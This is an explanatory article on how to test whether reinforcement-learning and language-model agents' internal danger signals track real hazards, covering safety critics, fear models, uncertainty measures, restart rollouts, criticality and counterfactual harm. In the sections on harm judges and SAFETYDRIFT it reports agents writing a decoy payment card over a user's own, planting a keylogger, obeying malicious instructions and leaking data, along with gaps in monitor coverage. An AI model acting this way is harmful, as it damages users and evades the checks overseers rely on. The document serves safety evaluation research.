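# Testing whether an agent's learned danger signals match real hazards

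## Danger signals inside agents and what they are trained to predict

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the *agent* learns by trial and error how to act in an *environment*. At each step the agent observes the current *state*, picks an *action* and receives a *reward*, a number that scores what just happened. The agent's *policy* is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state. An *episode* is one run from a starting state to an end, such as a finished game, a crash or a time limit. The *return* is the sum of the rewards still to come in the episode, usually with a *discount*, a factor slightly below one, that shrinks later rewards. Since the return can't be observed in advance, most agents learn a *value function*, which estimates the average return to expect from a state. A value function that takes both a state and an action is called a Q-function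 or critic.

Modern agents use neural networks, which contain many *latent variables*, quantities that the network computes internally and nobody observes directly in the world. A *danger signal* is any learned quantity inside an agent that people interpret as something like harm, risk, fear or uncertainty. Language models that use tools or carry out tasks are also agents, and they have danger signals too.

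The main question about any danger signal is whether the agent is in danger when the signal is high. Four terms help make this question precise. A *hazard* is a thing or condition in the environment that can cause harm, such as a cliff edge. A robot close enough to slip over the edge has *exposure* to the hazard, whether or not it slips. The *harm* is the fall itself. The robot's *policy risk* is the probability that it will fall within a stated number of steps if it keeps acting as it does now.

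An ordinary value function is not enough to signal danger, because it predicts an average. For example, if one driving policy always earns a return of 90, and another earns 100 on 95 runs out of a hundred and −100 on the five that end in a crash, both average 90. The survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a drone that achieves high data throughput by flying too close to obstacles, which earns a high reward but is unacceptable to its owner. Researchers have therefore built many separate estimates of danger, without agreeing on what they were estimating. *Modeling Risk in Reinforcement Learning* (Villalobos-Arias, Martin and colleagues, 2023) mapped 72 papers from 2017 to 2022 and reported that the field had no general definition of risk. A signal's inputs and training target are therefore a better guide to its meaning than its name.

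### Safety critics and the discount

A *safety critic* is a network trained to predict future failure or cost from a state and an action. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, set out a form that is still in use, under the name SQRL (safety Q-functions for reinforcement learning). Their critic learns from one kind of label, an indicator I(s) that equals 1 if state s is a failure, such as a robot on the ground or a dropped object, and 0 otherwise. Training pushes the critic's output toward this equation:

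$$Q_{\text{safe}}(s,a) = I(s) + (1 - I(s))\,\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[Q_{\text{safe}}(s',a')\right]$$

Here s′ is the next state, a′ is the action the policy picks there, 𝔼 is an average over chance, and γ is a discount between 0 and 1. In a failure state, the first term is 1 and the second is 0. In any other state, the score is γ times the average score one step later. The 1 at a failure spreads backward through the states that led to it, shrinking a little at every step, so nobody has to mark those states as dangerous.

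Because of that shrinking, the output is not a plain probability. A state n steps before certain failure scores γⁿ. With a discount of 0.99, certain failure scores about 0.6 at 50 steps ahead, 0.37 at 100 steps and just under 0.05 at 300 steps. Reading the 0.6 as a probability would wrongly suggest that the agent has a 40 percent chance of escape. An agent with a 61 percent chance of failing on the next step and no risk afterwards would also score about 0.6. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves the corresponding result for reaching safety. If a deterministic system arrives in a safe region after N steps, the undiscounted value is 1 whatever N is, while the discounted value is the discount to the power N.

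Srinivasan and colleagues used a discount to limit how far back the failure signal travels. Discounting also ensures that the equation has only one solution. For a harmless state that leads only to itself, the equation without a discount is Q = Q, which any number satisfies, so training has no definite value to converge to. With a discount, it becomes Q = γQ, which only zero satisfies. *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability* (Li, Tang and Azizan, 2026) proves more generally that discounting makes the update a contraction, meaning that each application brings any two estimates closer together, so there is exactly one solution.

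In the same paper, Li and colleagues give an exact interpretation of a discounted score. Suppose an episode ends at random after each step with probability 1 − γ, regardless of what the agent does. Their discounted safety value equals the probability that the agent stays safe until the episode ends. The SQRL score is one minus that value, so it is the probability that the agent fails before then. With a discount of 0.99, the episode lasts 99 steps on average. This random horizon makes the score poorly suited to a safety report, since policy risk must be measured over a fixed horizon.

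Discounting also affects safety guarantees. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers agents that must keep their probability of entering an unsafe state over T steps below a limit δ. With a discount γ of 1, a suitably designed limit on accumulated cost is enough to ensure this. With a smaller discount, the probability can exceed δ by an amount of order δT(1 − γ), which is comparable to δ for 100 steps and a discount of 0.99. Srinivasan and colleagues describe their critic's target inconsistently, as the "true probability" of failure in one place and a "cumulative discounted probability" in another.

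The score also depends on the policy that picks the later actions, represented by a′. Srinivasan and colleagues saw that training the critic on data from all the agent's past policies would make cautious actions look unsafe, because reckless early policies had often followed a cautious action with a foolish one. They instead trained it on the behaviour of a policy that the critic itself constrains by removing every action with a score above a threshold. The score therefore estimates how likely failure is while this filter is on. If the filter is switched off, the score no longer describes the policy the agent is following.

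SQRL made learning safer. A simulated four-legged robot fell on about 5 percent of its learning runs, roughly a third of the rate without the critic. In a navigation task with two lava pits, the agent walked around the pits when the threshold was 0.05 and crossed between them when it was 0.2. This is good evidence that the critic gave riskier actions higher scores than safer ones, but weak evidence that a score of 0.2 corresponds to one failure in five, because the researchers tuned both the threshold and the discount for each task.

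Later work keeps the recursion largely unchanged. *SEVI* (Shithil and Liu, 2026) applies it to robot arms that learn on real hardware, and adds a second output that estimates how well the training data support the risk estimate. To make the risk estimate pessimistic, it runs two critics and keeps the higher value. The intervention thresholds, set using 50 successful and 50 failed runs, were 0.44, 0.61 and 0.65 on three tasks, so a risk score of 0.5 would trigger an intervention only on the first task.

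Sometimes the only available label covers a whole run and doesn't show which step went wrong. *TraCeS* (2025) trains a violation estimator on such labels. The estimator assigns each step a credit, and the credits sum to the log probability that the run so far contains no violation. A strongly negative credit marks a step that contributed to a violation label. The credits are useful for assigning responsibility to steps already taken, but they don't forecast harm.

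### Fear models

An older approach skips the recursion and treats danger as a classification problem. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) addresses a problem with deep Q-networks, agents that learn their Q-function with a neural network. As such an agent gets better at avoiding a catastrophe, examples of the catastrophe disappear from its training data. The network then forgets them, and the agent repeats the mistake. The paper adds a separate *fear model*, which takes in a state and predicts whether catastrophe will follow within a set number of steps, the *fear radius*. During training, the agent subtracts a multiple of this prediction from the value it is learning, so it learns lower values for states predicted to lead to catastrophe.

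The labels are assigned in hindsight. Whenever an episode ends in catastrophe, the states within the fear radius go into a danger buffer and the earlier ones into a safe buffer. The model then trains on batches drawn half from each buffer, which inflates its scores relative to true frequencies when danger states are rare. If 1 percent of the states an agent visits are danger states, a perfect classifier trained on these batches would give a score of about 0.92 to a state that leads to catastrophe one time in ten, because the resampling multiplies the odds of danger by 99. A score of 0.5 would correspond to a true frequency of 1 percent. Such scores can rank states well, but they need to be corrected for the resampling before they can be read as frequencies. The buffers also hold states from throughout training, so the labels reflect what happened under past policies as well as the current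 one.

The fear radius raises a different problem, which Lipton and colleagues met in Cart-Pole, a standard task of balancing a pole on a moving cart. With a short radius, some agents survived for millions of steps and others kept failing. On the bad runs, the fear model's output rose above zero for exactly the five moves before each catastrophe, when it was too late to save the pole. On the better runs, it often hovered between 0.1 and 0.5. The output on the bad runs matched the training target, since catastrophe did follow within five moves, but the target was wrong for helping the agent avoid catastrophe. The researchers widened the radius to 20 for Cart-Pole and kept it at 5 for their other tasks.

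Later work has changed what goes into a fear score. *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning* (Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues, 2025) places an agent in a simulated sidewalk scene where death ends the episode without any penalty to learn from. The agent can learn fear without dying because the designers give it a few example sequences of danger. A memory network compares the agent's recent views with these stored examples, and the score is derived from cosine similarity, a measure of how closely two vectors point the same way. The score therefore measures resemblance to a remembered example, so it will be high for a harmless scene that looks like the example and low for a new hazard that looks like nothing in memory, even a deadly one.

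### Return distributions and ensemble disagreement

Some danger signals are by-products of learning about something else. A *return distribution* is the spread of total future reward that an agent predicts for an action, rather than just the average. In the driving example above, both policies average 90, but the worst 5 percent of outcomes average 90 for one and −100 for the other. This average of the worst outcomes is the *conditional value at risk*. Stachowicz and Levine (2024), in *RACER*, trained a small rally car to maximise it. They reasoned that rare crashes produce a small cluster of very low returns that barely changes the mean. Their car had fewer than half as many failures during training and became faster.

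The input is again a state and an action, and the training target is reward. The output is in units of reward, so it reflects danger only to the extent that the reward does. If the reward penalizes a crash only slightly, the distribution will hardly show it. A long delay can also produce the same low return as a crash. A later section covers how such distributions fail even as predictions of return.

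*Ensemble disagreement* comes from training several networks on the same task from different random starting points. The networks tend to agree where data were plentiful but may differ where data were scarce, so the spread of their answers serves as a measure of ignorance. RACER combined ensembles with return distributions by giving each network its own distribution. *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2026) keeps this design, measuring environmental chance by the variance in the lower tail of the return distribution and ignorance by the variation between ensemble members. Such measures often become danger signals only by being relabelled. Zhang (2026), in *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation*, makes a similar split for an agent that runs an electricity network, then interprets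 the chance component as operational risk and the ignorance component as a sign of anomalies.

### Harm encoders, world models and activation directions

An encoder compresses what an agent perceives into a short vector of latent variables. If designers train it against hazard or harm labels, part of that vector should come to track the kind of harm the labels describe. In *Embedded Safety-Aligned Intelligence via Differentiable Internal Alignment Embeddings*, Rathva, Srivastava and Mishra (2025) propose such a vector for groups of agents, whose length represents predicted harm to others. Their framework needs a harm signal from the designers. It also assumes that average harm rises with the vector's length, and the loss that trains the vector's forecasts compares them with the vector's own next value, not with measured harm. They present the framework as conceptual and leave experiments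 to future work, so the link between the vector's length and actual harm is still untested.

A *world model* is a network that predicts the next state from the current state and action. To get a danger signal from one, designers use it to predict the results of a sequence of actions, then apply a rule to the prediction, such as the smallest distance to an obstacle or the number of steps until that distance falls below a limit. The output is in familiar units (metres, steps), which is an advantage over most of the signals above. But the model was trained to predict the next state, and only the added rule concerns danger. Shithil and Liu point out that few training runs contain unsafe events, and that a world model's predictions can be optimistic in unfamiliar regions and make unsafe actions look safe.

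Language models need a different method, because nobody trains them with a danger output. Researchers look for a *direction* in the network's activations, the lists of numbers it computes while processing text. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (2026) uses a typical method. It averages the activations produced by texts labeled "fear", does the same for each of seven other emotions, and subtracts the mean of those seven averages from the fear average. The difference is the fear direction, and a new text's score is how far its activations lie along it. The score has no natural unit. It measures how much more a text resembles fearful text than joyful, angry or sad text, and does not measure anyone's chance of coming to harm.

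Such a direction can still respond to danger. In Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters with 171 different emotions, recorded its activations as it read the stories back, and extracted a direction for each emotion. They then gave the model messages from a user who had taken Tylenol, changing only the dose. Activation along the "afraid" direction rose as the dose approached life-threatening levels. Because only the number changed, frightening vocabulary cannot explain the result. But the danger was to the user, according to the user's own message, and the model's situation was the same at every dose. The researchers also found that these directions mostly follow whatever emotion is relevant to the text, including a fictional character's. A high "afraid" reading therefore doesn't show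 who is in danger or whether the danger is real. Anthropic adds that none of this shows whether the model feels anything.

### Why uncertainty is not danger

Return distributions measure *aleatoric uncertainty*, which is variation due to chance in the environment, such as a gust of wind or a loose stone. Ensembles measure *epistemic uncertainty*, which is ignorance due to limited data. More data will remove only epistemic uncertainty. *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (2025) makes the same distinction.

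Neither aleatoric nor epistemic uncertainty is the same as danger. A robot watching leaves blow about in a yard faces high aleatoric uncertainty but no hazard. An empty room it has never entered produces epistemic uncertainty but may be perfectly safe. Danger can also be present when both uncertainties are low. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) calls a state unviable if it is not itself a failure but leads to failure in finite time whatever the agent does. A car on ice that can no longer avoid hitting a wall is in such a state. An agent with plenty of experience of ice and walls could predict the crash exactly, so both uncertainties would be close to zero even though harm was certain.

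Definitions of risk based on uncertainty do not fit this case well. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues attribute one class of risk to chance outcomes and another to insufficient exploration. They observe that a hole in a deterministic world stops being a risk of the first class, because an agent with enough experience can always avoid it. That leaves their third class, in which the agent chooses an action although a better one exists. The car on the ice has no better action, so by these definitions it faces no risk.

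*Learning from World Feedback* (Wang, 2026) provides the clearest measurement of the gap. A simulated robot crossed an arena with eight fixed and four moving obstacles, which it could sense only by lidar (laser range-finding). Wang compared the disagreement among world models with the robot's actual closeness to an obstacle over about 50,000 states. The correlation was 0.11, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. It was 0.21 near fixed obstacles and slightly negative near moving ones, where a danger signal would be most useful. Once the robot has observed a moving obstacle, its path is easy to predict, so the models agree about it. They disagreed most in open space, where there were few obstacles and little training data.

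Wang also trained a small network on past collisions to predict whether the next step would end in one. Given a random collision state and a random safe state, the network scored the collision state higher 97 percent of the time. Disagreement did so 60 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50. The comparison favored the network because it was tested on the same label it was trained to predict, and it gives only one step of warning. Wang limits the finding to settings where the agent sees only part of its surroundings and the line between safe and unsafe is sharp. In simpler settings, uncertainty is a better proxy for danger. The result still rules out assuming by default that uncertainty and danger are the same.

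### Trained on danger, or read as danger afterwards

How to test a danger signal depends on whether it was trained to predict something in the world, and Wang's two signals differ in this respect. The collision predictor was trained to predict collisions, so its predictions can be checked against actual collisions. Disagreement had no such target and was interpreted as danger only after training, so the first step is to test whether that interpretation has any basis.

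To test a signal that was trained to predict danger, a tester first checks the training record for what counted as failure, over what horizon, under which policy and with what mixture of examples. The tester can then collect new episodes and compare the signal with the same target. A poor match means that the network learned the target badly. A good match does not show that the target was the danger that mattered, which is the question Cart-Pole raised. A signal that people only interpret as danger has no target to compare with, so the tester has to choose a harm, measure it independently and check whether the signal rises with it. The tester then has to consider other explanations, because the signal could be responding to novelty, noise or alarming words.

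| Danger signal | Does it learn from danger labels? | What to check first |
|---|---|---|
| Safety critic | Yes, from failure states | The discount, and whether the agent still follows the policy that the critic learned about |
| Fear model | Yes, from states before a catastrophe or from stored examples | The share of danger examples in training, and the fear radius |
| Harm encoder | Only if measured harm enters the loss | Whether it does |
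| World-model prediction | No; designers add a hazard rule | Whether imagined harms match those that really follow |
| Return distribution | Only through the reward | How much a harm lowers the return, and what else lowers it |
| Ensemble disagreement | No | Whether it rises near hazards at all |
| Activation direction | No | Whose danger it follows, and whether alarming words alone can raise it |

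One network can produce signals that need different tests. SEVI's critic produces a risk score trained on violations and an uncertainty score that is not. To check the uncertainty score, Shithil and Liu trained the critic on 10, 50 and then 100 percent of 200 recorded runs from one region where a robot often failed to insert a USB plug. The uncertainty fell as the data grew, as a measure of ignorance should, even though the region remained just as hazardous.

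## Measuring the danger an agent was exposed to

Testing a danger signal requires a separate measurement of the danger. Suppose an agent has five steps to walk along a ledge, one cell from a pit, and has a 0.01 probability of slipping in on each step. At least four different quantities could count as the danger it is in.

*Hazard proximity* is the distance between the agent and the hazard, which is one cell here. It is easy to record, but it doesn't reflect how sure-footed the agent is.

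*Policy risk*, which assumes that the agent keeps acting as it now does, is 1 − 0.99⁵ over the five steps, or about 0.049.

*Minimum risk* is the probability of harm if the agent takes the best available action at every later step. If the best policy leaves the ledge after one step, the agent faces the 0.01 chance only once, so minimum risk is 0.01.

*Criticality* is how much the expected outcome worsens if the agent acts at random for a stated number of steps. If each random action has a 0.25 probability of dropping the agent into the pit, the probability of a fall within five random actions is 1 − 0.75⁵, or about 0.76. If a fall counts as a loss of 1, criticality is the increase over policy risk, about 0.71.

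The probability of a fall from this state has three correct values, 0.049, 0.01 and 0.76, depending on how the agent acts next. A tester who looks at the signal first can justify almost any reading, calling 0.05 a good estimate of policy risk or 0.7 a good estimate of criticality. The tester therefore has to choose the quantity, the horizon and the harm before looking at the signal. The choice of quantity depends on what the signal is for. An alarm that stops the agent should track policy risk. An alarm that hands control to a better controller should track the gap between policy risk and minimum risk (0.039 on the ledge), because only that part of the danger is avoidable. Criticality suits a supervisor who worries that the agent's actions may be faulty.

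*Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* (2011) defines the risk of a state under a policy as the probability that the run ends in an error state, with no time limit. *Safe reinforcement learning for probabilistic reachability and safety specifications* (2020) separates the probability of reaching an unsafe state under a given policy from the smallest probability that any policy can achieve, and derives a different set of safe states from each. With a tolerance of 0.02, the ledge is safe by minimum risk and unsafe by policy risk. The names for these risks vary between papers. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, for example, use "policy risk" to mean a policy that allows an outcome when a better one was available.

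### Simulator labels and restart rollouts

The simplest source of ground truth is a simulator, which can log the distance to every hazard and flag each fall or collision. These labels are exact, but they cover only the events that somebody thought to program. They also record outcomes rather than risk. About 95 of every 100 walks along the ledge end without a fall and are labeled "safe", although all 100 carried the same risk.

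*Restart rollouts* measure risk directly. The tester saves the complete state at the moment of interest, runs the agent forward from it many times with fresh random numbers, and counts how many runs end in harm within the chosen horizon. If the agent follows its own policy, the fraction of runs that end in harm estimates policy risk.

The cost is in the number of runs. For a true risk p and N rollouts, the standard error of the estimate is

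$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

If a state has a 2 percent risk of harm and the tester runs 200 rollouts from it, the standard error of the estimated risk is about 1 percentage point. The tester would expect four harms, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 0.5 to 5 percent. That is too wide to reliably distinguish the state from one with a 4 percent risk. Reducing the standard error to a tenth of a point takes 20,000 rollouts per state. Rollouts are therefore most practical for common harms, or for groups of similar states whose results the tester can pool.

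*RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to robot arms driven by vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. The harm was failing to complete the task within a time limit. The researchers saved the state of both the simulator and the policy every 8 or 10 steps, and ran 128,340 continuations. Each saved point got four continuations at first, and points near the decision threshold got 16. Because four runs can mislead, they used a cautious estimate of the success rate, the lower quartile of the values plausible given the results. With this estimate, two successes out of four would not pass a threshold of 50 percent. They also checked that a restored run without added randomness reproduced the original.

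In one set of 66 failed runs, only 14 contained a saved point from which the policy had at least an even chance of success by carrying on. The number rose to 34 when the researchers also allowed a scripted recovery, in which the arm paused, released its grip if necessary and drew back. So in 20 runs, the policy was likely to fail from every saved point, although a better action was available at one or more of them. A signal that matched policy risk at those points would have overstated minimum risk. Even the larger number gives only an upper limit on minimum risk, because an untried recovery might have worked more often. Under other conditions, the scripted recovery made success less likely.

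Restarting an agent from a recorded point may misstate the risk it faced there if the tester restores the physical state but not the agent's internal state. *FailPoint-X* (2026) restarts robot policies from points in failed runs, and a check before each of its 10,368 rollouts found no difference between the restored physical state and the recorded one. But the policy restarts with no queued actions and no memory of earlier observations, so the results describe a policy that has just been switched on in that position, which may behave differently from one in the middle of a task. The paper also runs each policy only three times from each point, which is enough to compare policies over hundreds of points but not to estimate the risk at any one of them.

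Some simulators have hidden variables that the record doesn't contain, so the tester has to fill them in with a guess that fits the observations. *Selecting Belief-State Approximations in Simulators with Latent States* (2025) finds that choosing between such guesses by comparing the observations they produce can fail when combined with the most natural way of running rollouts. A later section covers two errors that corrupt restart rollouts.

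### Criticality and safety margins

Restart rollouts can also measure criticality. Grushin, Woods and colleagues (2024), in *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning*, define the *true criticality* of time step t as

$$c(t,n;\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R_\gamma] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi'(t,n)}[R_\gamma]$$

Here R_γ is the discounted return from step t onward, π is the agent's policy, and π′(t,n) is the same policy with its next n actions replaced by random ones. The result is in units of reward. Their algorithm estimates it in four steps:

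1. Run the agent under its own policy for t steps and save the state.
2. Let it continue under its own policy for h more steps, and add up the discounted reward.
3. Return to the saved state, take n random actions, give control back to the policy, and add up the discounted reward over the same h steps. Repeat this N times with new random actions and take the average.
4. Subtract the average in step 3 from the total in step 2.

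The algorithm assumes that the environment is deterministic and that the tester can save and reload its state. If the environment involves chance, the tester must repeat step 2 and average the results. If the environment is deterministic but the tester cannot reload its state, the tester can return to the same point by replaying all the actions from the start. If both assumptions fail, the method doesn't work.

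Stopping after h steps causes a *horizon error* because later rewards go uncounted. If random actions change the reward by the same average amount at every later step, the missing share of the discounted total is γ^h, where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, keeping that share to 1 percent requires 459 steps. However, a crash 500 steps later would hardly count in the discounted total, so a tester who cares about late harms should leave out the discount.

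The *sampling error* comes from using a limited number of trials. Grushin and colleagues ran at least ten trials for each estimate and continued until the 95 percent margin of error, calculated from the spread of the results, was at most 0.2 units of reward. This rule assumes that the results are normally distributed, which is a poor assumption when disasters are rare. If one random sequence in twenty leads to a fall, ten trials will contain no fall about 60 percent of the time. When that happens and the ten results are identical, the measured spread is zero, so the procedure stops and gives a criticality of zero.

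The researchers acknowledge that true criticality is also low when the agent's own actions are the problem, because it compares random actions with those actions. If the agent on the ledge is about to walk into the pit, its policy risk is 1. Five random actions would reduce the probability of a fall to 0.76, so its criticality is negative. Comparing with the best possible policy would avoid this, but finding that policy is often impractical. Grushin and colleagues also rejected using the variance of the return under random actions, which can be higher when acting at random does less harm. Suppose that one of 21 actions earns 100 points and the other 20 lose 100. Acting at random then lowers the agent's return by about 190 points on average, with a variance of about 1,814. If the 21 rewards are instead spread evenly from −100 to 100, acting at random lowers the return by only 100 points on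 average, but the variance doubles to about 3,667.

Collecting the data for two games and two agents took about a week on one desktop computer, so the algorithm is too slow to run while an agent is acting. The researchers therefore pair it with a *proxy criticality*, a quick score that should rise and fall with the true value. Their score is the difference between the agent's highest and lowest Q-values for the available actions, or between the log probabilities of its most and least likely actions. An earlier paper, *Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (Grushin, Woods and colleagues, 2023), points out that the usual test of such scores misses critical moments where the score is low, because testers inject bad actions only where it is highest and look for a drop in reward. To find such moments, the researchers sampled from 1,000 episodes, choosing half the moments at random and spreading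 the other half across the range of proxy values.

The researchers used these pairs of proxy and true values to compute *safety margins*. A safety margin is the largest number of random actions the agent can take from the current moment while keeping its expected loss within a chosen tolerance, with about 95 percent confidence. On held-out data, the 95 percent bounds held 93 to 100 percent of the time. This is good evidence that the margins work as statistical limits on criticality, including for agents whose proxy is noisy.

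Their best-known result concerns Beamrider, an Atari game in which the player's ship shoots at enemies. For an agent trained with an algorithm called A3C, 47 percent of losses occurred when the safety margin was among the lowest 5 percent. For an agent trained with another algorithm, APE-X, 22 percent did. With an uninformative score, about 5 percent of losses would fall in that range. The researchers suggest that supervising 5 percent of decisions could prevent almost half of the A3C agent's losses.

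That would be hard to achieve in practice, because the researchers took the reading just before the ship was destroyed. With a tolerance of 0.5, the APE-X agent's margin four steps before destruction averaged 0.99 random actions, against 0.97 over whole episodes, so it gave no warning. The A3C agent's margin was already low at that point, at 0.82 against an average of 3.09. No supervisor stepped in, so the experiment doesn't show how many ships one could have saved. The researchers also compared the proxy with actual losses rather than with true criticality, which they expect to be low when the agent's own policy loses the ship. They say the proxy stays high because the agent learned it from similar moments in which the choice of action mattered.

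The later paper *Where Small Mistakes Matter* (Ciftci, Kang and colleagues, 2026) uses small errors instead of random actions. It defines criticality as the worst damage that a limited error in one action can do. It trains one network to push a robot's actions off course, within a fixed limit, and another to predict how much this raises the chance of failure. When a robot picks up a hammer, this predicted score peaks as the gripper lines up with the handle, before any contact. Small errors suit robots better than random actions do, because a trained robot is more likely to miss by a few millimetres than to swing its arm at random. But the score is a learned estimate, and the paper tests it mainly by training robots with extra weight on high-scoring moments, which raised average success on four simulated tasks from 48.5 to 61.5 percent. This shows that the score is useful, but a tester who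 wanted ground truth would still have to apply the errors and count the failures.

The same experiments show that distance can be a poor proxy for criticality. Weighting the training by the robot's closeness to the object it had to handle reduced average success to 2 percent. Closeness stays high while the robot holds the object, including during long stretches when a small error does no damage.

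*Defining a Metric-Driven Approach for Learning Hazardous Situations* (Fiorino, Naeem and colleagues, 2024) offers a measure between distance and criticality, the Hazard Indicator, which is the probability of reaching a failure state within a few steps. A second version, the Risk Indicator, weights each failure by its cost. In most of the tests, on a 10-by-6 grid, the agent had three steps and moved in each of the four directions with probability 0.25. Under those settings, the Hazard Indicator gives the policy risk of an agent that always moves at random, whatever the real agent would do. The researchers found that long horizons made the indicator less useful, which makes sense because a random walker on a small grid will eventually reach the failure state from anywhere, so every cell ends up with a score near 1.

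### Near misses, human labels and the final state of the world

Harms are often too rare to count, and many agents act where nobody can restart the environment. Near misses, such as a car stopping a few centimetres from a wall, are more common than crashes, and counting them doesn't require a simulator. But it is hard to decide how close an agent must come to harm for the event to count as a near miss. A threshold based on distance alone will register many near misses for a skilled driver in a narrow garage, and none for a fast car that stayed well clear of a wall only because of a gust of wind.

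Fragility is a better criterion than an ordinary success label, which doesn't distinguish a precarious success from a stable one. Among the successful cube-stacking runs that Ciftci and colleagues scored, one with high average criticality left the cube balanced on the edge of its support, where a slight deviation would have toppled it, while one with low average criticality left the cube in the centre.

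People can also label states or whole runs. They can recognise harms that no programmer anticipated, but only if the harms appear in the record. This limit matters most for language-model agents, which can do damage in files and accounts that nobody looks at. *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World* (Setia, Neekhra and Gupta, 2026) measured how much the record leaves out by giving the same language model, acting as a judge, two kinds of evidence. One judge read the agent's trajectory, meaning its actions and messages. The other judge did not see the trajectory and used read-only tools to inspect the files, settings and accounts that the agent left behind.

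In two test environments, a file system and a web browser, the trajectory judge found 53 percent of confirmed harms. Counting a run as harmful if either judge flagged it raised this to 94 percent. In one case, the agent wrote a decoy payment card in place of the user's own, which looked like an ordinary write in the trajectory. On OS-Harm, a set of 150 computer-use runs with human labels, the two judges together found 77 percent, and the trajectory judge alone found 67 percent.

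Inspecting the final state also has gaps. The state judge could not tell a deleted file from one that had never existed. It missed a keylogger that had not yet recorded anything, and runs in which the agent obeyed a malicious instruction but changed nothing. Those runs matter for testing danger signals because an attempt that fails by luck is still evidence of high policy risk. Eighteen of the 127 harms escaped both judges.

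The wider coverage also brought more false alarms on OS-Harm, with 15 among the 86 runs labeled harmless, compared with 6 for the trajectory judge alone. Some of these may be real harms, because OS-Harm's human annotators worked from the trajectory and would have missed any harm visible only in the final state.

Giving one judge both kinds of evidence was not a good substitute. On OS-Harm that judge, which already had an account of events, made about half as many tool calls as the state judge (12.6 per run against 24.1) and found 69 percent of harms. When the agent could choose its own route, simple programmed checks caught one of four open-ended harms, while the state judge caught all four. For example, a check that looks for a stolen file under one name misses it if the agent saves it under another.

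### Momentary and accumulated exposure

All of these methods can measure the danger of a single moment or of a whole run, and the two can differ greatly. The agent on the ledge has a 1 percent chance of falling on each step, but if it stayed there for 100 steps, its chance of falling at some point would be 63 percent.

Limiting the risk of each step doesn't guarantee a limit on the risk of the whole run. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) studies shields, which are filters that block an agent's unsafe actions. One common type blocks an action only if it raises the minimum risk of the current state by more than a set factor. In one example, such a shield permits two actions in a row, but a policy that takes both exceeds the overall risk limit of 0.1. Whether the second action is acceptable depends on whether the agent has already taken the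 first.

For a language-model agent, exposure can also build up because earlier actions change what later ones can do. Sending an email is usually harmless, but it can cause a leak if the agent has just read a file of passwords. *SAFETYDRIFT* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) tracks this with a three-part state: the most sensitive data the agent has accessed so far, the most powerful type of tool it has used, and whether its actions can be undone. The first two can only rise. Twelve rules assign each of the 60 combinations to one of five levels: safe, mild, elevated, critical or violated.

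The researchers ran an agent based on Claude Sonnet 357 times across 40 simulated office and technical tasks. They used 285 of these runs to estimate the probability of moving from each level to each other level in one step. If P is the table of these probabilities, raising P to the power h gives the probability of reaching "violated" within h steps. This model is called an absorbing Markov chain because the next level depends only on the current one and an agent that reaches "violated" never leaves it.

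Averaged over all tasks, the chance of a violation within five steps was 46 percent from the mild level and about 30 percent from the critical one. The mild level looked worse because the average mixed different tasks. Mild states came mostly from research and communication tasks, where every run ended in a violation, while critical states came from every kind of task. Within communication tasks, the chance was 85 percent from the mild level and 97 percent from the elevated one. In system administration and code debugging, it was below 5 percent from every level. The same level of accumulated exposure can thus mean very different policy risks, and a tester who pools tasks may conclude that a good signal ranks danger in the wrong order.

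Dhodapkar and Pishori also report that every agent will eventually commit a violation if it runs unsupervised for long enough. This follows from their model, which has no level for finishing the task, so a run can end only in a violation. In their data, only 4 percent of system administration runs contained one. They accept that the probability of a violation within a limited number of steps is what matters in practice.

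Their monitor detected 94.7 percent of violations in 72 test runs, on average 3.7 steps in advance, with false alarms on 11.8 percent of safe runs. A language model that judged each step separately detected 52.6 percent. The comparison favors the monitor because its predictions are based on the same state variables that define a violation. A run counts as violated once the agent has accessed sensitive data, used the network and done something irreversible. The labels don't depend on what an email contained, so an agent that removed all private details would still count as having leaked them. The result is good evidence that the monitor predicts exposure, but weaker evidence about how often anyone came to harm.

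### Harm compared with what would have happened otherwise

Counting harms can still mislead if they would have happened anyway. A car on ice that can no longer avoid a wall has a minimum risk of 1, as does a patient whom no treatment can save, because harm follows whatever the driver or doctor chooses. None of those remaining choices caused the harm. To measure how much harm an agent's decision added, a tester has to compare the outcome with what another decision would have produced.

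*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) shows why we can't use success rates to make this comparison. In its example, half of the patients with a disease die without treatment. Treatment 1 cures 60 percent of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom recover on their own. Treatment 2 cures 80 percent and kills the other 20 percent. Both treatments therefore have a survival rate of 80 percent. Treatment 1 has zero harm because it kills nobody. Treatment 2 has a harm of 0.1 because half of the 20 percent it kills would have lived without it.

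Their definition first sets a *default action*, such as no treatment. For an action a that led to outcome y, the harm is the average amount by which the person would have been better off under the default, ignoring the cases in which the person would have been worse off:

$$h = \sum_{y^*} P(Y_{\text{default}} = y^* \mid a, y)\,\max\{0,\; U(y^*) - U(y)\}$$

Here U is how good an outcome is for the person, and y* is an outcome that the default might have produced. The "max" prevents benefits to some people from cancelling harms to others. Treatment 1 has a benefit of 0.3 and no harm, and treatment 2 has a benefit of 0.4 and a harm of 0.1, so both have a net gain of 0.3. A signal trained on average outcomes would score them equally.

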